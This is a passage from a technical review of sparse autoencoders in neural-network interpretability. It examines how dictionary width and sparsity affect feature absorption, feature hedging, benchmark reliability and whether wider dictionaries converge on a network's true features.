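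Other scores got worse, including those for absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. To measure SCR, researchers train a classifier on data in which, say, profession and gender are correlated, delete the few latents most closely tied to gender, and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising profession. Karvonen and colleagues favour the explanation that a wide SAE splits a concept such as gender over many latents, so deleting twenty of them removes less of it, but they found that deleting more latents did not reverse the trend. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, so that its first latents have to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. Its SCR score generally improved with width, and its absorption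 score got only slightly worse.

Later work has made the SCR result much weaker evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that SCR scores could fall as an SAE was trained for longer, which would rank an untrained SAE best. When many latents were deleted, SCR was also negatively correlated with how well SAEs had recovered the known features in artificial data. Scores on a related deletion test, targeted probe perturbation, also got worse with training. Leask and colleagues had found that scores on that test generally declined with width in their GPT-2 SAEs, so this decline is weak evidence too. Chanin did not audit the absorption score.

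Even sound tests may not separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence. On many of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. The variants differed in their number of nested levels, not their total width, so the result does not apply directly to comparisons of width. Still, if one width scores slightly higher than another in a single run, the difference may be due to the seed.

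Dictionary width seems to matter little, on average, for classifying text from a few latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) averaged results over many datasets and found a very slight advantage for smaller widths. Leask and colleagues limited the classifier to a single latent and found that the best width varied by dataset. Averaging can hide such differences, because a concept may have its own latent at one width and be split among several at the next.

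The clearest drawback of wider SAEs is that their latents fire less reliably. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, for sensitivity, meaning how reliably a latent fires on the kind of text that normally activates it. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Wide SAEs have more latents that rarely fire, but the decline remained after controlling for how often latents fire.

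*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found a similar decline in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, concentrated in the rare latents that a wider dictionary is supposed to add. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents fell from 0.998 to 0.956. The number of latents allowed to fire on each token grew along with the width, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Too little training does not seem to explain the decline, because the gap between the widths for rare latents grew from 0.009 after 200,000 tokens to 0.065 after ten million.

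Wider SAEs can therefore have latents that are easier to describe but also more likely to miss text that fits the description. SAEBench's description score can overlook these misses because, like the test that Quirke and colleagues used, it randomly selects the passages where a latent is inactive. A wider SAE may still suit an analyst who wants examples of a narrow concept, but it is a poor choice for a monitor that has to catch every instance.

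### Choosing a width, and choosing an answer

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they doubt that an SAE of any one size will provide such a set. They advise researchers to try several widths and use the one that suits the task. *Gemma Scope* (2024) makes this easier by including SAEs for the same layer at every doubling from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents.

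An analyst who is free to choose the dictionary width may pick one that gives the result they want. Suppose someone expects to find a latent for deception and searches SAEs of eight widths. If each SAE had an independent 5% chance of containing a latent that looked like one by accident, the chance of finding at least one would be 34%. Someone who hoped to report that the model had no such feature could examine only the narrowest SAE. Either analyst could claim to have chosen the width to suit the task.

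How serious this is depends on the task. If the aim is to classify text, the analyst can choose the width on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another, where a bad choice will show up as poor accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* takes a stricter approach, using the same three widths (16,000, 131,000 and a million latents) throughout its experiments so that as few decisions as possible depend on the test data. Claims about what the network's features are can't be checked for accuracy in this way, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with.

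Zhang and Wang argue that if a layer has some ideal number of concepts, an SAE with fewer latents must omit or mix concepts, and one with more must have dead or duplicate latents. But the ideal number depends on the level of detail the analyst chooses. It is smaller at the level of "weekday" than at the level of "Monday". Dead latents also don't reliably show that an SAE is too wide. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, yet it still had latents for concepts that the smaller SAEs lacked.

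*Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) is a typical example of how applied studies choose a dictionary size. It studied networks that outline tumours and other structures in brain scans, and trained SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. The smallest had broad latents that were hard to interpret, and the largest had many dead ones, so all the experiments used 16. This is a sensible compromise, and the paper reports the comparison, so readers can see the reasons for it.

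The reported results depend on the SAE's width to different degrees. Ahmed and colleagues changed the activations of latents linked to edema, the swelling around a tumour, in a network trained on adults and applied to children. The overlap between the network's outlines of edema and the correct ones rose from 39% to 74%. This improvement was measured on the network's output, so it would stand even if another width divided edema among more latents. They also report that networks trained on adult and on child patients share 58.9% of their latents, compared with 36.1% for networks trained on adult patients and on healthy brains. These percentages count latents, so they could change with the width. If a wider SAE splits a shared latent differently in each network, one match becomes several mismatches, and the percentage falls although neither network has changed. Repeating the matching at width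 settings of 8 and 32 would show how far the percentages move and whether the adult and child networks still share a larger percentage of their latents than the other pair.

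## Sparsity level and features that fail to fire

In SAEs with a wide dictionary or a low L0 (few latents active on each input), latents are more likely to fail to fire on text that fits their description. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced many of these failures to a cause it called feature absorption.

### A task with known answers

To count misses, Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a token, a property that is not open to dispute. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few completed lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line about "dog". The model does well on this task, so it must represent first letters somewhere. The researchers recorded its activation vector at the word in question.

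For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores a vector by how far it extends along one direction. They used 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. If the probe correctly classifies a token as starting with S, the vector contains that information, and an S latent that doesn't fire has failed to detect it. They identified the S latent as the one whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest.

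None of the Gemma Scope SAEs tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, matched the probes' F1. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0.

In one SAE with an L0 of 59, the latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of that word fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing it lowered the model's score for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the "short" latent was carrying the information that the word starts with S.

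### Why silence is cheaper

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" with perpendicular unit vectors, s and w. It then represents the token "short" as s + w, which an SAE can reconstruct in two ways.

| | Direction of the "short" latent | S latent on "short" | "Short" latent on "short" | Active latents | L1 cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | w | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
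| Absorbed | (s + w)/√2 | 0 | √2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The L1 penalty falls by the same amount as for the "blue square" latent, but this time the general latent remains. If its encoder direction becomes s − w, its activation is still 1 on every S word except "short", where it is 0. Chanin and colleagues prove that gradually moving the S information from one latent to the other lowers the L1 penalty at every step and keeps the reconstruction exact, so gradient descent can follow the falling loss. Their proof lets decoder directions grow longer, but the penalty also falls at every step if their length stays at one.

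If "short" makes up 10% of the S words in a text, the S latent's recall drops to 90% while its precision stays perfect. A wider dictionary can hold latents for more individual words. If these cover another 30% of S words and absorb the letter in the same way, recall falls to 60% and precision stays perfect.

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific feature rarely or never occurs without the general one. In a toy experiment with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, even though the SAE had enough latents to represent every feature.

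Examining a latent's activations, whether strong or weak, can't reveal the problem, because "short" has an activation of zero. Finding it requires starting from the concept and testing the latent on a random sample of S words. A sample of 20 would include at least one miss 88% of the time if 10% of S words were absorbed, but only 18% of the time if 1% were.

In some cases, whether a latent counts as firing depends on the analyst's cutoff. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs where both features were at full strength, and did not fire when the general feature dropped to 0.75. An analyst who counts every positive value as active would record 0.22 as a hit, while one who uses a cutoff of 0.3 would record a miss.

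### Measuring the absorption rate

The test for absorption has its own thresholds:

1. Find the latents for a letter, starting with the best one and adding another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
3. On each token, estimate how far zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the right letter relative to the average wrong one.
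4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and think any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. The test probably underestimates absorption, since it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

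The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The absorption rate rose with width and fell as L0 increased, though it varied widely between letters. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average rate of 19% in BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, trained on layer 12 of the same model.

### Too few active latents, or too many

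Absorption makes the general latent fire unreliably but leaves its direction intact. A low L0 can also corrupt latents' directions. Suppose that feature b is present on 60% of the inputs that contain feature a, and that an SAE can activate only one latent on those inputs. If that latent's direction is a alone, the average squared error is 0.6. If the direction is a + 0.6b, the error is 0.16 when b is present and 0.36 when it is absent, which averages 0.24. The mixed latent reconstructs neither kind of input exactly, but its average error is less than half as large.

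Correlation matters here because the SAE also has a constant offset. If b were equally common on all inputs, the offset could supply its average amount, and including b in the latent for a would not help. A latent therefore tends to include a positive amount of the features that usually accompany its own, and a negative amount of those that are usually absent when its own is present.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this on artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative. They suggest that a latent for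 French poetry in a real SAE could contain a meaningless negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

A larger version had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, probably because spare latents allow many different combinations to reconstruct an input well. The reconstruction error then no longer favours the correct directions, but it doesn't systematically penalise them either.

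At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features had 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. Raising L0 later may not fix the features. SAEs that began training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 ended up with the correct features, but those that began at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong ones.

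### Looking for a suitable L0

Because the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at a range of L0 values and computing the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions in each. Latents that mix in the same features have more similar decoder directions, so less mixing should lower the average. On the 50-feature data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

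They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents were tested on more than 100 tasks and also did best at an L0 near 200. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

This is decent evidence that very low values do harm, but weaker evidence for 200 specifically. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range above the bend, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In the first-letter study, which used the same model, the best values were lower than 200. Single latents identified first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and rare letters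 such as Z were identified best at the lowest setting. The two studies used different types of SAE and scored them differently, so neither refutes the other, but "the correct L0" seems to depend partly on which features one cares about.

A single L0 setting may be too high for some latents and too low for others. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs, projections onto the decoder directions suggested that some latents were cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, degraded less at high L0.

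### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Mixing also occurs when a feature has no latent of its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features. The second feature occurred only with the first, on 20% of the inputs that contained it. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. Raising the sparsity penalty did not reduce the mixing, because the mixed latent fires no more often than one that represents only the first feature. When the two features were independent, the latent represented only the first, and the offset absorbed the second feature's average.

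Hedging and absorption respond to width in opposite ways, so an analyst who narrows a dictionary to reduce absorption will get more hedging.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | The sparsity constraint | The reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Effect on the general latent | It goes silent on some inputs | Its direction contains part of another feature |
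| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without them. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. Among SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far greater in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it was above zero at every size.

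L0 had little effect on this measure. This need not contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, because the measure detects only mixing with features that gain a latent when the dictionary grows. A low L0 can cause mixing between features that already have latents, and adding 64 more latents would not necessarily undo this mixing.

### Benchmarks with known features

Real models have no list of known features to check an SAE's latents against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large artificial substitute with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, many are correlated, and 34 are active on an average input. The benchmark's standard SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models almost certainly also have fewer latents than there are features.

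The researchers trained five SAE designs with L0 values from 15 to 45 and scored each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its direction. The best average F1 was about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same vectors with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The vectors therefore contained the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate it even though every feature was linear. This weakens the argument that SAEs perform poorly on language models only because real features are not linear.

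Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as in the first-letter study. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite mediocre reconstruction. The design with the best reconstruction, which picks latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had poor latents. As the features' directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its latents got worse.

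Most of the SAEs did well at an L0 of about 25, not 34, as one would expect if 4,096 latents cover only some of the features active on each input. A suitable L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width, so an analyst can't choose the two separately.

The benchmark reproduces several patterns that researchers had seen in language models, including the ranking of Matryoshka SAEs and the gap between SAEs and probes. Hierarchy, correlation and overlapping directions are therefore enough to produce those patterns. This doesn't show that real networks contain them in the same proportions, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchies. For the same reason, the figure of 0.88 is weak evidence about any real model. A design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to do better on a language model, but success on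 the benchmark doesn't guarantee that a design will work on one.

### Changing the training objective

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of its nested dictionaries:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summing over a list of sizes m

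Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,000 and the "short" latent comes later. The reconstruction of "short" from the first 2,000 latents then excludes the "short" latent, so its error would rise if the S latent didn't fire. On toy data with a known hierarchy, general latents stopped firing when specific ones fired in an ordinary SAE, but not in the Matryoshka SAE.

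The new setting is the list of sizes. It matters because the method does not prevent absorption between two latents that enter at the same size, since every term in the sum includes both or neither. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed sizes and sizes drawn at random for each batch. The method makes reconstruction somewhat worse and training somewhat longer. It also increases hedging, because the inner dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* recommends weighting the levels differently to balance absorption against hedging, but this adds more settings and eliminates neither problem.

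Jin and colleagues take another approach, cross-sample consistency regularization (C2R), which adds a penalty to an ordinary SAE's loss:

penalty = λ × average over latents i of ρᵢ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Latent j is the one whose decoder direction is most similar to latent i's, and ρᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. The length ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch of inputs. In a batch with 100 S words, ten of which are "short", the earlier example works out as follows.

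| | L1 cost | ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ | ρ² | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 110 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 104 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, and the new penalty opposes it. Jin and colleagues emphasise the sum of lengths, but in this example it rises by only 6%, and nearly all the pressure against absorption comes from ρ², which discourages similar directions. OrtSAE, an existing design, penalises similar directions without using the lengths, so it is a useful comparison. The table gives averages over five seeds for SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption.

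| Design | Absorption rate | Similarity to the nearest latent | Preservation of the model's predictions (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.960 |

All three remedies reduce absorption by more than half. The Matryoshka SAE reduces it most but slightly lowers fidelity. C2R does not measurably lower fidelity here, but its advantage over OrtSAE is within the margin of error. C2R and OrtSAE both penalise similarity between latents directly, so the drop in that similarity is not independent evidence for either method.

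The size of the reduction depends on λ. In single runs, absorption was 19% at λ = 0.1, 13% at 1, 6% at 5 and 4% at 10. Jin and colleagues chose 5 because it was the largest value they tried that did not harm the model's predictions. That rule is sensible, but the analyst's choice of λ still partly determines how often a general latent fails to fire. The penalty may also push apart directions that are similar in the network, as those of related concepts often are, a risk Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

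On Llama-3-8B, C2R reduced the absorption rate from 14.7% to 4.1%, and the Matryoshka SAE reduced it to 3.5%. On Qwen3-8B, the rate was only 0.7% with a plain BatchTopK SAE, so there was little to improve. All these rates come from the first-letter task, and a method that protects 26 spelling features might do less for other hierarchies, such as medical conditions. Lower absorption also does not make a dictionary reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features in another run or at another sparsity level.

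## Do larger dictionaries converge on real features?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues doubted that any single width would yield a final set. Two theories from 2026 give proofs with nearly opposite answers. In the first, an SAE with an L1 penalty keeps splitting features as long as it has spare latents, whatever the network contains. In the second, if the network has a fixed set of features, wider SAEs recover more and more of them. The proofs start from different assumptions, so both can be correct. The dispute is over which assumptions fit real networks and the SAEs people train on them.

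### What every optimal dictionary must satisfy

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, William Dorrell assumes nothing about how a network represents concepts. Dorrell takes the reconstruction loss with an L1 penalty, lets every latent take its best possible activation on each input instead of computing it with an encoder, and asks which dictionaries no small change can improve. In such a dictionary, any two latents a and b must satisfy

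min (z_b / mean z_b) ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max (z_b / mean z_b), over the inputs on which a is silent.

Here z_b is the activation of b, its mean is over all inputs, and θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. (The full condition covers all the latents at once.)

Unrelated latents can satisfy the condition at any angle. If b fires with strength 1 on 5% of inputs, its mean is 0.05, so the ratio ranges from 0 to 20 while a is inactive. The middle term always lies between 0 and 2, which is within those limits. Now suppose a is "dog" and b is "labrador". "Labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is, so both limits are zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical.

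The reason is the exchange Chanin and colleagues found between the S and "short" latents. Moving a little of the "dog" information into the "labrador" latent lowers the L1 penalty at any angle except zero.

An SAE can avoid the problem by splitting "dog" into breeds or by absorption, which Dorrell treats as splitting with one extra category, "none of the others". In both cases, the SAE lacks a reliable "dog" latent because of its objective, so the missing latent is not evidence that the network lacks a general representation of dogs.

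Adding latents splits features further. As with "blue square", one latent pointing straight at an input gives a lower loss than two that share it, so when latents are plentiful, the best dictionary describes each input with one latent. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the SAE's constant offset. Adding latents therefore stops helping once there is one for each ray needed to reach all the data, apart from inputs so close to the offset that ignoring them gives a lower loss than encoding them. Cross-shaped data needs four rays, and a dictionary with room for 30 latents used only four. Activations from a language model seldom fall exactly on the same ray, so the number of latents they need could approach the number of distinct inputs.

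Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among the roughly 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none violated it on the web text used for training. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Activations from other layers also produced violations, with more in layers further from layer 8. Most violations were hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words, which are rare in English, fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was.

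The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs might suggest, because a single input can make a pair pass. If b has a mean activation of 0.01, it only has to reach 0.02 once while a is inactive to satisfy the upper limit at any angle, so a hierarchy with rare exceptions passes. The failures on other data are more informative. GPT-2 did not change, but concepts that vary separately in English web text became nested in French, and the dictionary no longer fit them. An SAE trained on French would presumably have learned different latents.

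### If activations are sums of atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network has M atomic features, each with its own direction, and that every activation vector is a sum of positive amounts of at most K of them. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the vector to determine which features are present and in what amounts.

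If every combination of K atoms occurs in varied enough amounts, the atoms are the only economical description. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with fewer than M latents can describe all the vectors exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K latents at once. Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. That word is enough until a tree appears alone, and then the speaker needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

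Real SAEs probably have far fewer than M latents, so the more useful theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small. Suppose an SAE has m latents, activates at most K of them on each input, and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It then recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms outside the m most common)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, and the constant C does not depend on m or M. The atoms must not always occur together. As m grows, the total on the right shrinks, and the list of guaranteed atoms lengthens from the most common downwards. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

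The number of atoms that the theorem guarantees an SAE will recover grows slowly with the SAE's width, m. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, this number grows with the square root of m, so an SAE 256 times wider is guaranteed to recover only 16 times as many atoms. SAEs trained on artificial data with known atoms recovered many more than the guaranteed number, which suggests that the guarantee is an underestimate in practice.

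The theory leads to three predictions:

- Many latents in a small SAE have counterparts in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data share latents for the atoms that are common in both datasets.
- A wide enough SAE has latents for both a parent feature and its children.

The prediction about parents seems to contradict Dorrell's result because the two assume different objectives. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and add no other penalty. If the limit leaves room for both "dog" and "labrador", combining them does not lower the loss, whereas under an L1 penalty it always does. Their theorem also compares only dictionaries whose directions are well separated, which rules out a dictionary with a slightly different latent for every input. Ordinary SAE training does not require this separation, so a real SAE could learn such a dictionary.

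### Tests at widths from 512 to 131,072

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which lets a search engine, for example, compare texts by meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on vectors for about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the width from 512 to 131,072 and raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the width grew. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE.

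| Width | Active latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The number of persistent latents in the Gemini SAEs rose with width from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the recovery principle predicts. But the headline figure of about 70% is for width 4,096, and the share was lower at the other two widths in the table. For Gemini, the share also fell at every width when the smaller SAEs had 128 active latents, like the largest ones. Width does not explain every mismatch, since two Gemini SAEs with 4,096 latents that differed only in their seed matched on 87%.

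A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is convenient for the theory because a latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.707 to each. "Blue square" would therefore count as a match for "blue" at 0.7, but not at 0.8. Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, both for directions and for the correlation between activations. They applied the same thresholds when matching Gemini latents to Nemotron latents by their activations, and the choice made a large difference there. At width 131,072, about 27,000 latents (21% of the dictionary) had a match at 0.5, compared with about 11,000 (8%) at 0.7.

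To test the prediction about different data, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five sets of texts. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the SAE trained on another set. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually near zero. Excluding matches where another candidate also passed the threshold lowered the SAE range only slightly, to between 25% and 57%. This is good evidence that SAEs do not simply reproduce the statistics of one dataset. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, though, because two of its directions can rotate freely if the data vary about equally along both. One of the five sets also contained the other four, so some comparisons used overlapping data.

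Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. At widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The theory predicts this, but almost any other theory would too, since an SAE trains on more examples of a common pattern and can estimate its direction better.

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with k-means at 512 to 131,072 clusters. As the number of clusters grew, all the clusters became smaller, while wider SAEs kept a similar number of common latents and added rarer ones. Part of this contrast follows from the methods. K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, so 256 times as many clusters must be 256 times smaller on average, and one cluster cannot contain all the texts about food if another contains those about cheese. An SAE can activate a food latent and a cheese latent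 on the same text. The comparison shows that a wider SAE doesn't merely cut the data into finer pieces, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that atoms cannot be identified from the shape of the curves.

They tested the prediction about hierarchies on the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the classification of species. They picked the best latent for each category on half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. No SAE could detect continents reliably until the input included the question of which continent the city was in.

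Some parent features disappeared and then returned. The table shows the share of words in each of four groups that activated the best Gemini latent for "starts with a".

| Width | Active latents | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions also contained some of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules, and argue that they break up into atoms once an SAE has enough latents and is allowed to activate enough of them. The number of active latents (L0) seems to matter more, since the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents. An analyst who sees a parent feature vanish should therefore try raising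 L0 before concluding anything about width.

### Features that are curves

Both theories describe a dictionary of single directions, but some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In several language models, the activation vectors for the days of the week lie roughly on a ring, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. A ring lies in a plane, so a few latents could span it. Alternatively, many latents could each cover a short arc. A wider SAE would then divide the same ring into shorter arcs, and the additional latents would not represent new features.

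The L1 penalty favors tiling. Any point on a ring of radius 1 can be reconstructed exactly from the two nearest of n evenly spaced directions. The average L1 penalty for this reconstruction is 1.27 with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Each extra latent lowers the penalty by less than the one before, and the penalty can never fall below 1.

Whether a larger SAE discovers more features depends on how it allocates its extra latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this allocation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.) They assume that the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a curved feature falls in proportion to 1/n^β when n latents represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion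 to the number of latents. If β is smaller, latents accumulate on common curved features, which delays the discovery of rare ones. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents were tiling the curved one.

Michaud and colleagues also found evidence against this outcome. Although SAEs trained on higher-dimensional hollow spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off, it levelled off at about two latents per dimension when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature occurred at different strengths. This is the number needed to span the space, because a latent can only add its direction, not subtract it.

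The plateau may come from the encoder rather than the objective, since tiling would lower the L1 penalty at every strength. An encoder compares a weighted sum with a fixed cutoff, and a strong input at an angle to a latent's direction can produce the same sum as a weak input along it, so no single cutoff can pick out a narrow arc at all strengths. If so, Dorrell's wide limit describes the solution that minimizes the loss, and real SAEs fall short of it because their encoders are simple.

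Michaud and colleagues checked public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B for the many nearly parallel latents that heavy tiling would produce. Few latents had a close neighbour. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, they examined those with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in each case the neighbour was dead. This is evidence against thousands of latents tiling a single ring, but not against moderate tiling, since neighbours among 24 evenly spaced latents on a ring have a similarity of only 0.966. It also does not rule out tiling on higher-dimensional shapes.

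Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways SAEs can represent such shapes. In capture, one small group of latents spans the shape and is active across all of it. In shattering, different latents cover different regions with little overlap. In dilution, the regions overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole shape. On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, capture was best when about four latents were active.

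Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE, including TopK and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. All of them diluted concepts such as days, colours and years. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after they outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupies. They suggest that this explains why SAEs trained on the same activations find different latents, because latents can tile a curve equally well from many starting points.

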